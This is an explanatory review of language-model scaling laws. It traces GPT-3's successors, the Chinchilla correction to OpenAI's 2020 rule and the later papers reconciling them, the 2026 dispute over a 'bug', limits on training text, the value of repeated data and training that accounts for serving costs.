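*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants in a discussion of GPT-3 expected scaling trends to continue for much larger models. One compared training at this scale to running a particle accelerator, because it needs large teams with different kinds of expertise.

Rivals to GPT-3 took about a year to appear. Ganguli and colleagues charted a spike in announcements of models with 100 billion to 530 billion parameters, from companies in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They attributed this growth to the predictability of scaling and the models' usefulness in products such as search engines, and thought prestige also played a part. The timing cannot separate these motives, and it would look much the same if companies had ignored the equations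 and copied a model that worked.

The next table compares GPT-3 with four of its best-known successors. The last column gives the recommended model size for the same compute, calculated with the constants from the 2020 study.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size under the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | about 290 billion |
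| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | about 290 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | about 600 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | about 400 billion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | about 1.3 trillion |

All five developers favoured size over data, as the 2020 study had advised, but none went as far as its formula recommended. Megatron-Turing NLG came closest and was the only one of the five models trained on fewer tokens than it had parameters, which Henighan and colleagues had warned the rule would eventually lead to. PaLM was less than half the recommended size. These comparisons are approximate because the formula's constants come from one dataset and one way of dividing text into tokens.

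The numbers are not enough to determine whether a developer used the 2020 laws or took GPT-3 as a template. There is good evidence that Jurassic-1's developers copied from GPT-3. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Jurassic-1* that GPT-3 had inspired their model. They tried in part to reproduce the composition of GPT-3's training data, and they adopted its batch size and learning rate.

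AI21 Labs gave its Jurassic-1 model a different shape from GPT-3. Lieber and colleagues followed a theory that a model of this size should have about 80 layers, and they used 76, whereas GPT-3 has 96. The two models had the same average accuracy, 66.7%, on a set of ten tasks. This fits the 2020 finding that shape matters little, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of shape, because Jurassic-1 also has a vocabulary about five times larger. The larger vocabulary lets it represent the same text with 28% fewer tokens, so its 300 billion tokens cover more text than GPT-3's.

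*New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum post from August 2021, expressed puzzlement at Jurassic-1's size, because earlier trends had suggested a successor at least ten times larger than GPT-3. A developer that read the laws as an instruction to build the largest possible model would have gone beyond Jurassic-1's 178 billion parameters. Money and engineering probably limited the model's actual size. AI21 Labs needed more than 800 processors for many months, and storing the parameters took over 356 gigabytes of memory, while a single processor then had at most 80.

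Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) also emphasized engineering in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. They presented Megatron-Turing NLG as the largest model of its kind and began with the infrastructure and the method for dividing the work among processors. Nvidia makes the processors and Microsoft rents out computing, so both had a reason to demonstrate such a system whatever the laws implied. DeepMind's account of Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), focuses more on the effects of scale and includes a section on how performance improved with size. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) describes PaLM as the first language model that Google trained with Pathways, its new system for large-scale training, which suggests that PaLM also had more than one purpose.

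### The scaling hypothesis and its critics

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, made the strongest public case for building models far larger than GPT-3. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. If it is right, large enough networks will develop abilities such as reasoning and planning during training, so researchers do not need to discover a special mechanism for them.

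Gwern had expected the benefits of scale to weaken by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and stayed on the scaling curve, even though its design was old and its training method simple. It could also learn a new task from a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not.

The essay offers an explanation of why scale might produce general abilities. A large network contains many possible partial solutions, some of which memorise examples while others capture a rule. When there are only a few examples of addition, memorising them is easier. As the number of examples grows, memorising them takes up more of the network's capacity, until a general procedure for adding becomes the simpler way to predict the text. The same pressure across thousands of tasks might produce a general ability to learn.

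Larger models also looked affordable. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million and thought that models with trillions of parameters would need budgets of $10 million to $100 million, even without better methods. Under the 2020 rule, a model with one trillion parameters would fit within that budget, since it would need about 11 times GPT-3's compute, or some $55 million at the same price. But Gwern also estimated from the graphs that models would beat many benchmarks by the time they reached ten trillion parameters. A model of that size would need about 250 times GPT-3's compute and cost well over $1 billion.

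Gwern nonetheless doubted that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. The wave of models in 2021 showed that he had underestimated the appeal of scaling.

The hypothesis concerns abilities, but the scaling laws predict only loss. Gwern acknowledged this gap, asking how anyone could predict which abilities would emerge and when, and observing that standard benchmarks had largely missed what was most impressive about GPT-3. The account of memorising and rule-learning is plausible, but neither the 2020 curves nor GPT-3's place on them tests it.

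In 2020, GPT-3 made large gains on LAMBADA, a test that some researchers had used to argue against further scaling. The test asks a model to supply the last word of a passage. Doubling the size of a recent model had raised accuracy by only 1.5%, and these researchers concluded that more hardware and data were "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the best score from 68% to 76%, and to 86% when its input included worked examples. Part of the test had appeared in its training text, but OpenAI found that this made little difference. The result is a reason not to infer a limit from one small improvement, but it does not show that gains will continue on every task. GPT-3 did little better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

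The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been among the most persistent critics of scaling. In a 2020 article, *The Next Decade in AI*, he urged researchers to give AI systems explicit models of the world and to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which manipulates concepts according to rules. More recently, in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, he argued that Meta and xAI, which had both spent enormous sums on large models, had run two of the most expensive experiments in history and that both had failed. He wrote that Meta's latest model was good but not what its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had hoped for, and that Elon Musk had admitted that his company xAI was "not built right first time around".

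These cases are weak evidence against the scaling laws because Marcus gives no losses for either company's models, and Musk's remark is at least as consistent with poor management. Disappointing products are still relevant to the investment argument, since they show that a company can spend heavily on compute without getting the return it expected.

Marcus's broader claim, that scaling up prediction will not be enough, is harder to dismiss. In 2020, OpenAI's own researchers wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that scaling pure prediction would probably hit limits, because training treats every token as equally important and gives the model little contact with the physical world. They suggested having models learn goals from people, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and adding images, none of which is the symbolic machinery that Marcus recommends.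 But once developers add these methods, a system's success no longer shows how far pretraining alone would have taken it.

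## What did the 2022 Chinchilla study correct?

DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected OpenAI's 2020 rule for splitting a compute budget between model size and training data. The 2020 rule put most of any extra compute into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the compute. By their estimate, the largest models of the day were much too big for the amount of text they had been trained on, including DeepMind's own Gopher, which was about four times too big. They agreed with OpenAI's researchers that loss falls predictably with scale and that an efficient training run stops before the model converges.

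### Finding the best size by experiment

The researchers trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of those in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways.

In one method, the researchers trained models of various sizes, up to 10 billion parameters, and compared their training curves. They trained each size four times, with the longest run covering 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. In every run, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the planned end. The researchers then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. These losses all came from the last 15% of a run, when the learning-rate schedule was almost complete.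 Kaplan and colleagues had instead relied on losses from partway through much longer runs.

The fixed-compute method is the most direct. The researchers picked nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each one. Within a fixed budget, smaller models train on more tokens than larger ones. A plot of final loss against model size forms a valley, because models below the best size are too small to make good use of their data and models above it have trained on too little. They fitted a parabola to each valley to find the best size for that budget.

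The remaining method fits a formula for loss to all the final results and uses it to calculate the best split. The table compares the results with the 2020 rule. The rule's figure for Gopher is scaled up from the 4.68 billion parameters the rule gives for 10²¹ FLOP.

| Method | Growth of model size | Growth of data | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 67 billion |
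| Fixed compute | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | just over 60 billion |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 40 billion |
| 2020 rule | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | about 480 billion |

The researchers repeated the fixed-compute analysis on C4, a collection of web text, and on computer code from GitHub. The exponent for model size was 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on the GitHub code, so the finding that model size and training data should grow at nearly equal rates also held outside DeepMind's own dataset.

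If parameters and data grow at the same rate, their ratio stays constant. By the training-curve method, it is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, and one with a trillion needs about 21 trillion. Substituting D = 20N into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 120N², so the best model size is roughly the square root of C/120. At the 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP that the researchers used as Gopher's budget, this comes to 69 billion parameters. A model the size of GPT-3 would need 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times what OpenAI used. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget. It ignores the cost of running the model afterwards.

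Extrapolating these trends is less reliable than the agreement between the methods suggests. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the first, middle and last third of their training-curve results separately, the slopes differed, suggesting that the best model size grows more slowly at large compute budgets. They did not include this slowdown in their recommendations and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. They also trained on less than one full pass through their data, so the results do not cover training on repeated text.

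### The formula and the best split

The fitted formula has the same shape as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues used in 2019:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from its limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues published these values:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

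To find the best split, fix the compute C and replace D with C/(6N), which leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A × N^−α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where a small change in N lowers one term by exactly as much as it raises the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Solving it for N and D gives:

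N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponents depend only on α and β. If the two are equal, model size and data each grow as the square root of compute. If loss falls faster with model size than with data (α greater than β), data should grow faster than the model, because a few extra parameters already do the job on the size side. With α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, model size grows as C^0.46.

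The table applies the formula to 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, using the more precise exponents 0.3392 and 0.2849 because rounding them noticeably changes the results.

| Parameters | Tokens the budget allows | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 4.8 trillion | 0.130 | 0.100 | 1.924 |
| 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |
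| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.143 | 1.922 |
| 280 billion | 340 billion | 0.053 | 0.212 | 1.959 |

At 280 billion parameters, Gopher's size, the shortage of data adds four times as much loss as the limit on model size. Loss also changes very little near the optimal size. A model with 70 billion parameters comes within 0.005 nats of the minimum loss, so a developer can choose a convenient size near the optimum with little increase in loss.

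### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They chose a size at the upper end of their estimated range partly because of how much data they had. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, slightly fewer than the budget in the table allows. The researchers say the two models used the same compute. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, Chinchilla used about 17% more, but a more detailed count puts Gopher's total at 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above that estimate for Chinchilla.

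| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (average of 62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| TruthfulQA (no examples given) | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

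Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model more than seven times its size, on nearly every test the two shared. In an earlier exercise, 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that mark more than a year early.

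The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher is strong evidence that smaller models trained on more data work better, but it does not measure how much of the gain came from the change in model size and data alone. DeepMind also used an improved optimizer for Chinchilla and stored its parameters at higher precision during training. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes alone clearly lowered the loss. The tokenizer and data mixture also differed slightly. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. The researchers therefore gave less weight to tests of text prediction.

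A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of splitting compute between parameters and training data. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the recommended model size was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 rule and 2.86 billion under the training-curve method. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. They did not test the prediction at any budget between this one and Gopher's, which was nearly 600 times larger.

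### Why the two studies disagreed

If a method underestimates the best model size for small compute budgets and gets it about right for large ones, the line on log-log axes will be too steep and the exponent too large. Most of the errors that researchers have since found in the 2020 analysis work this way.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warmup, then lower it gradually so that the model can settle. Kaplan and colleagues planned this decline over about 130 billion tokens for every model, so the learning rate was still close to its peak after 10 billion tokens. This made short training look less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that planning a decline more than 25% longer than the training run noticeably raises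 the final loss, but they did not show that this changes the best split between parameters and data.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They recreated the 2020 set-up with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time. The 2020 paper gives two exponents for model size, 0.88 as first measured and 0.73 after correcting for inefficient batch sizes. The experiment started from the uncorrected exponent.

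| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decline | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With tens of thousands of tokens, this takes up much of a small model's computation but very little of a large one's. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute count. According to Porian and colleagues, that excluded about 10% of the compute for the larger models in their range and about 90% for the smallest.

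The warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, regardless of model size. Many small models should have finished training before then, but they had to get through the warmup to perform well, which made it look as though small budgets called for small models and a lot of data. The fixed batch of half a million tokens caused a similar problem because it left efficient small models only a few hundred steps to learn. Porian and colleagues solved this by choosing the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size.

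Matching the learning rate's decline to the length of each run barely changed the exponent. The final set-up had no decline, yet it still reproduced the Chinchilla result. The DeepMind team was right that a well-chosen decline lowers the loss, but it does so for large and small models alike, so the best size hardly changes. Small differences in the exponent still matter for planning. For Chinchilla's compute budget, Porian and colleagues got a best size of 183 billion parameters with the matched decline and 77 billion after tuning the optimizer.

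Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a simpler explanation by a different route. It concerns the embeddings, the tables for tokens and positions that Kaplan and colleagues left out of N. Pearce and Song found that the total in DeepMind's models was close to:

total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. For a model with N of 1 billion, the embeddings add about 5%. At 10 million they double the total, and at 1 million they make up more than 80% of it. The 2020 study went down to models with fewer than a thousand parameters.

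The two researchers used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models covering the 2020 range of sizes, then analysed the curves without counting the embeddings. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the formula's constants they used, compared with the 0.73 published in 2020. They also trained five tiny models, and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had a much smaller effect.

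The two explanations overlap because in many models the last layer reuses the token table, so a researcher who ignores the embeddings is likely to ignore the last layer's compute as well. Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73 to this omission, while in the table above it accounts for less than half of a wider gap. The step-by-step experiment is stronger evidence on this point because it used many more real models, but the size of each step may depend on the order of the corrections. Both papers support the Chinchilla exponent and trace the error mainly to small models.

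In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still repeated an older explanation, attributing the 2020 result to the use of losses from early in training instead of losses from runs trained to convergence. That can't fully explain why the two studies differ, because the Chinchilla runs also stopped well short of convergence.

### The error in Chinchilla's own formula

The three Chinchilla methods did not fully agree. The fitted formula put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters, well below the other two estimates. Its margin of error was also suspiciously narrow, with Hoffmann and colleagues reporting a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for its exponent.

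Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated without access to the original data. The researchers, from the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, downloaded a figure from the paper and extracted the position and colour of each point. The positions gave model size and compute, and the colours gave the loss to within about 0.01. This recovered 245 of the 400 or more training runs. They dropped five unusual points and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240:

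L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to two mistakes. The Chinchilla paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The more precise figure was still in comments in the paper's source files. The fitting software also stopped too early, because the Chinchilla team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to meet the software's test for a finished fit. The early stop also explains the narrow margin of error, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs. Members of the Chinchilla team confirmed the fitting error.

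The next table shows the best split that each set of constants implies for 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Constants | Best size | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Published, higher precision | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refitted | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The refitted formula agrees with the other two methods and with the model DeepMind built, so the correction strengthens the case for the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. But anyone who planned a training run from the published constants would have chosen too small a model. Rounding the exponents to two decimal places alone made the recommended model a fifth smaller.

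The new constants are not precise either. The constant 2,085 has a standard error of about 1,300, because a larger constant with a steeper exponent fits the data almost as well. The best exponent for model size is 0.51, plus or minus 0.02. The five dropped points were the runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute. Including them would not make the published constants correct, but the formula may be unreliable for models trained on very little data.

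The ratio also depends on the training data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite one later study confirming that model size and training data should grow at nearly equal rates, and another that found the same general pattern but a lower optimal ratio for higher-quality text. A 2025 robustness check renewed confidence in the Chinchilla results. For planning, 20 tokens per parameter is a sensible starting value, but developers should measure the ratio again on their own data.

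### Forecasting with and without a floor

The studies also differed on how loss falls with compute. The 2020 compute law has an exponent of about 0.05 and no floor, meaning no minimum loss that remains however much compute is used. The refitted Chinchilla formula has a floor, and the loss above it falls with an exponent of αβ/(α+β), which is 0.178. Pearce and Song attribute the difference in exponents to the 2020 study's small models, its exclusion of embedding parameters from the model size, and its lack of a floor term.

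Leaving out the floor can by itself produce much of the gap. Suppose the refitted formula is exactly right and a forecaster measures the lowest achievable loss at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP. A power law without a floor, fitted through those two points, has an exponent of 0.052, almost the same as the 2020 exponent. The table extends both curves.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with a floor of 1.82 | Loss with no floor |
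|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 2.60 |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 1.82 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 1.43 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.86 | 1.13 |

Within the measured range, the losses predicted by the two curves differ by at most about 0.05. At 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used to train Gopher, the curve without a floor has already fallen to the other curve's floor. Reaching a loss of 1.90 would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP according to the curve without a floor and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 500 times as much, according to the other.

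The estimated loss floor is uncertain. Correcting the Chinchilla fit raised it from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the refitted curve is only about 0.04 above its floor, so any forecast of loss at that scale depends mostly on the estimated floor. Pearce and Song still recommend including a floor in the fit, along with counting all parameters and all compute, and the table shows why.

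### The 2026 dispute over a "bug"

In the summer of 2026, Diogo Almeida, who worked on optimising language models at OpenAI when the 2020 paper appeared, published a blog post called "Scaling Laws, Honestly". The title echoed Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), a review from 24 June with a section on reconciling the two studies. 新智元 brought Almeida's claim to a wide audience with a Chinese article, *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, accusing OpenAI in the headline of a bug that wasted a trillion in compute. According to the article, Almeida's post opens by stating that the original scaling law was wrong because of a bug. The article also quotes Sander Dieleman, a researcher at DeepMind, as saying that the bug had probably led the industry to waste a great deal of compute on oversized, undertrained models.

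*Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a commentary from early July, gives a milder picture of Almeida's position. It reports that he admitted to having missed the problem himself and was asking for a corrective note on the 2020 paper. The commentary also traces the viral article's most striking extra claim, that models learn French grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than English, to a reader's comment under Almeida's post.

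Whether "bug" is the right word depends on which fault it refers to. 新智元 blames the learning-rate schedule, but correcting the schedule in experiments made little difference to the exponent. According to 新智元, the learning rate sank towards zero as each run neared its end, progress levelled off, and the researchers mistook this for a model that had nothing more to learn. However, the 2020 rule was determined by the points where training was most efficient, and in the recreation of the 2020 set-up these never went beyond 10 billion tokens. By then, a schedule of 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%.

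Leaving out the last layer's compute is closer to an ordinary mistake, and it had a large effect. But Kaplan and colleagues had a reason for excluding the embeddings, and they disclosed both that choice and the fact that they hadn't tested higher learning rates for short runs. The evidence fits several poor choices of method better than a single hidden coding error. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* goes further and argues that any team working under the conditions of 2020 would have obtained the same biased curve. That is too generous, because researchers in 2020 could have counted every parameter or shortened the warmup for small models.

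Dieleman's point about wasted compute holds up better, and the refitted formula gives a rough estimate of the waste. A model of the best size could have matched GPT-3's predicted loss with about 60% of its compute, Gopher's with half and Megatron-Turing NLG's with a third. These figures are only rough because they apply constants from DeepMind's data to models trained on other text. At Gwern's estimate of $5 million for GPT-3, the excess was about $2 million. Megatron-Turing NLG used less than three times as much compute as GPT-3, so its excess would also be in the millions of dollars, far below a trillion. The estimate covers only training, and an oversized model also costs more every time someone uses it.

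## How did the correction change training plans?

The Chinchilla correction made training text scarce. A developer with 100 times the compute now needed ten times the data, up from about 3.5 times under the 2020 rule. GPT-3 had trained on about a twelfth of the text the new rule recommended. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that Megatron-Turing NLG would have needed 11 trillion tokens, or over 30 terabytes of text.

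Many developers then deliberately went far past the Chinchilla ratio, training small models on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. Later, they began spending heavily on stages of training that neither the 2020 laws nor the Chinchilla laws describe.

### How much text is there?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in the essay "chinchilla's wild implications" (2022) that high-quality training data would soon become a bottleneck. The first version of Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers would use all of it by 2024. The 2024 revision raised the estimate of the stock to about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to 2028.

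Two findings account for most of the increase. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train better models than curated collections of books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues got a median of 510 trillion after allowing for the uncertainty in each number. The table gives their estimates for this and other stocks of data, before any adjustment for quality. They counted an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens.

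| Stock | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | no estimate |
| Video | 1,350 | no estimate |

Only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text seemed good enough to train on. Repeating that text during training could increase its effective size by up to five times. With both adjustments, the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

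Villalobos and colleagues compared this stock with the growth of training datasets, about 2.4-fold a year. They estimated that if developers keep to the Chinchilla ratio, a single training run will need the whole stock in about 2028, at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The largest training set they listed for 2024 was the 15 trillion tokens of Meta's Llama 3. *Common Corpus* (2025) gives 36 trillion for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which is 2.4 times as many a year later. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but datasets growing at that pace would pass 300 trillion tokens after about two and a half more years.

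More recent publications give different estimates of the stock of public text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and describes training sets as approaching this limit. That figure matches Epoch's 2022 estimate, which Llama 3's training set had already exceeded. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl alone at more than 300 billion pages and probably over 100 trillion tokens, with 3 to 5 billion pages added every month. This fits the 2024 revision, which is the better guide for planning even though the top of its interval is ten times the bottom.

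Scaling could continue for a while after public text runs out. Developers can keep enlarging models while the data stay fixed, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could produce the same gains as up to 100 times more compute before levelling off. Private messages and social media posts would delay the limit by about a year and a half, but using them would seriously compromise privacy. Text written by models is the most plentiful alternative. In 2024 OpenAI's systems reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Training on such text has reliably improved models mainly in fields like mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

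### What repeated text is worth

The 300 trillion figure depends on how much a model improves when it is trained on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on datasets repeated up to 1,500 times. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

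They fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. The constant R*, which sets how quickly repetition loses value, is estimated at about 15. The table applies the formula.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent fresh text | Average value of a repeated token |
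|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 × U | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6 × U | 80% |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 × U | 36% |
| No limit | 16 × U | 0% |

Even a few passes over the data greatly increase the compute that a developer can use, because model size grows in proportion to the number of training tokens. With 15 trillion unique tokens and the Chinchilla ratio, one pass is enough to train a model with 750 billion parameters, using 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four passes are enough to train one with 3 trillion parameters, using 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 16 times as much compute.

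Other researchers have adopted the formula. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses it to compare ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, with diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps. The diffusion models did better when training text was scarce.

In the formula, an extra pass over the data always helps at least slightly, but some of Muennighoff and colleagues' own models got worse partway through training, including those that made 44 passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check against a single pass over the same text ended with higher loss than the single pass.

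Chai and Xiong measured the value of repetition directly. For each model size, they plotted loss against the amount of fresh text, then used the curve to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula puts this point at about 25 passes regardless of the ratio of tokens to parameters.

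Both studies found that four passes over the data at the Chinchilla ratio raise the final loss only slightly. Their results differ for heavier repetition, and the newer measurements give reason to doubt that 16 passes are as useful as ten times as much text. However, Chai and Xiong tested only models with at most 361 million parameters and trained them without weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small and makes repetition less harmful. The break-even point for a large, well-tuned model could be higher.

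Their experiments also explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether large models suffer more from repetition. When every model trained on the same billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to fewer than four for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number for web text stayed near four. The best number of passes thus depends on the amount of unique text per parameter. When that text is limited to a fixed amount, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves therefore reach a point where neither a larger model nor another pass lowers the loss. For 500 million tokens, that point came at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes.

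A single repetition limit for all of a developer's data is too crude, because the effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text and the order of the repeats. After 16 passes through the data, a small model trained on computer code had a loss well above its lowest, while one trained on books was still at its lowest. Repeating each portion many times in a row did far more damage than repeating the whole collection.

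### Why developers left the Chinchilla ratio

A company that serves a model to millions of users pays for every token the model reads or writes for them, a cost that the Chinchilla rule leaves out. Serving takes only the forward pass through the network, about 2 × N FLOP per token. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model that reaches a chosen loss with the least total compute:

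total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

Here S is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. The Chinchilla condition for the best split is αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Accounting for serving multiplies the right-hand side by 1 + S/(3D), so a large S favours a smaller N and a larger D. Overtraining means training a model on more data than the compute-optimal amount to get the same loss from a smaller model.

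In one of their examples, a developer wants a model as good as a compute-optimal one with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. The table shows the calculation, first with the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published and then with the values Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. Compute is in units of 10²² FLOP.

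| Constants | Parameters | Training tokens | Training | Serving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 13 billion | 620 billion | 4.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| Published | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 5.6 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Refitted | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Refitted | 7 billion | 580 billion | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

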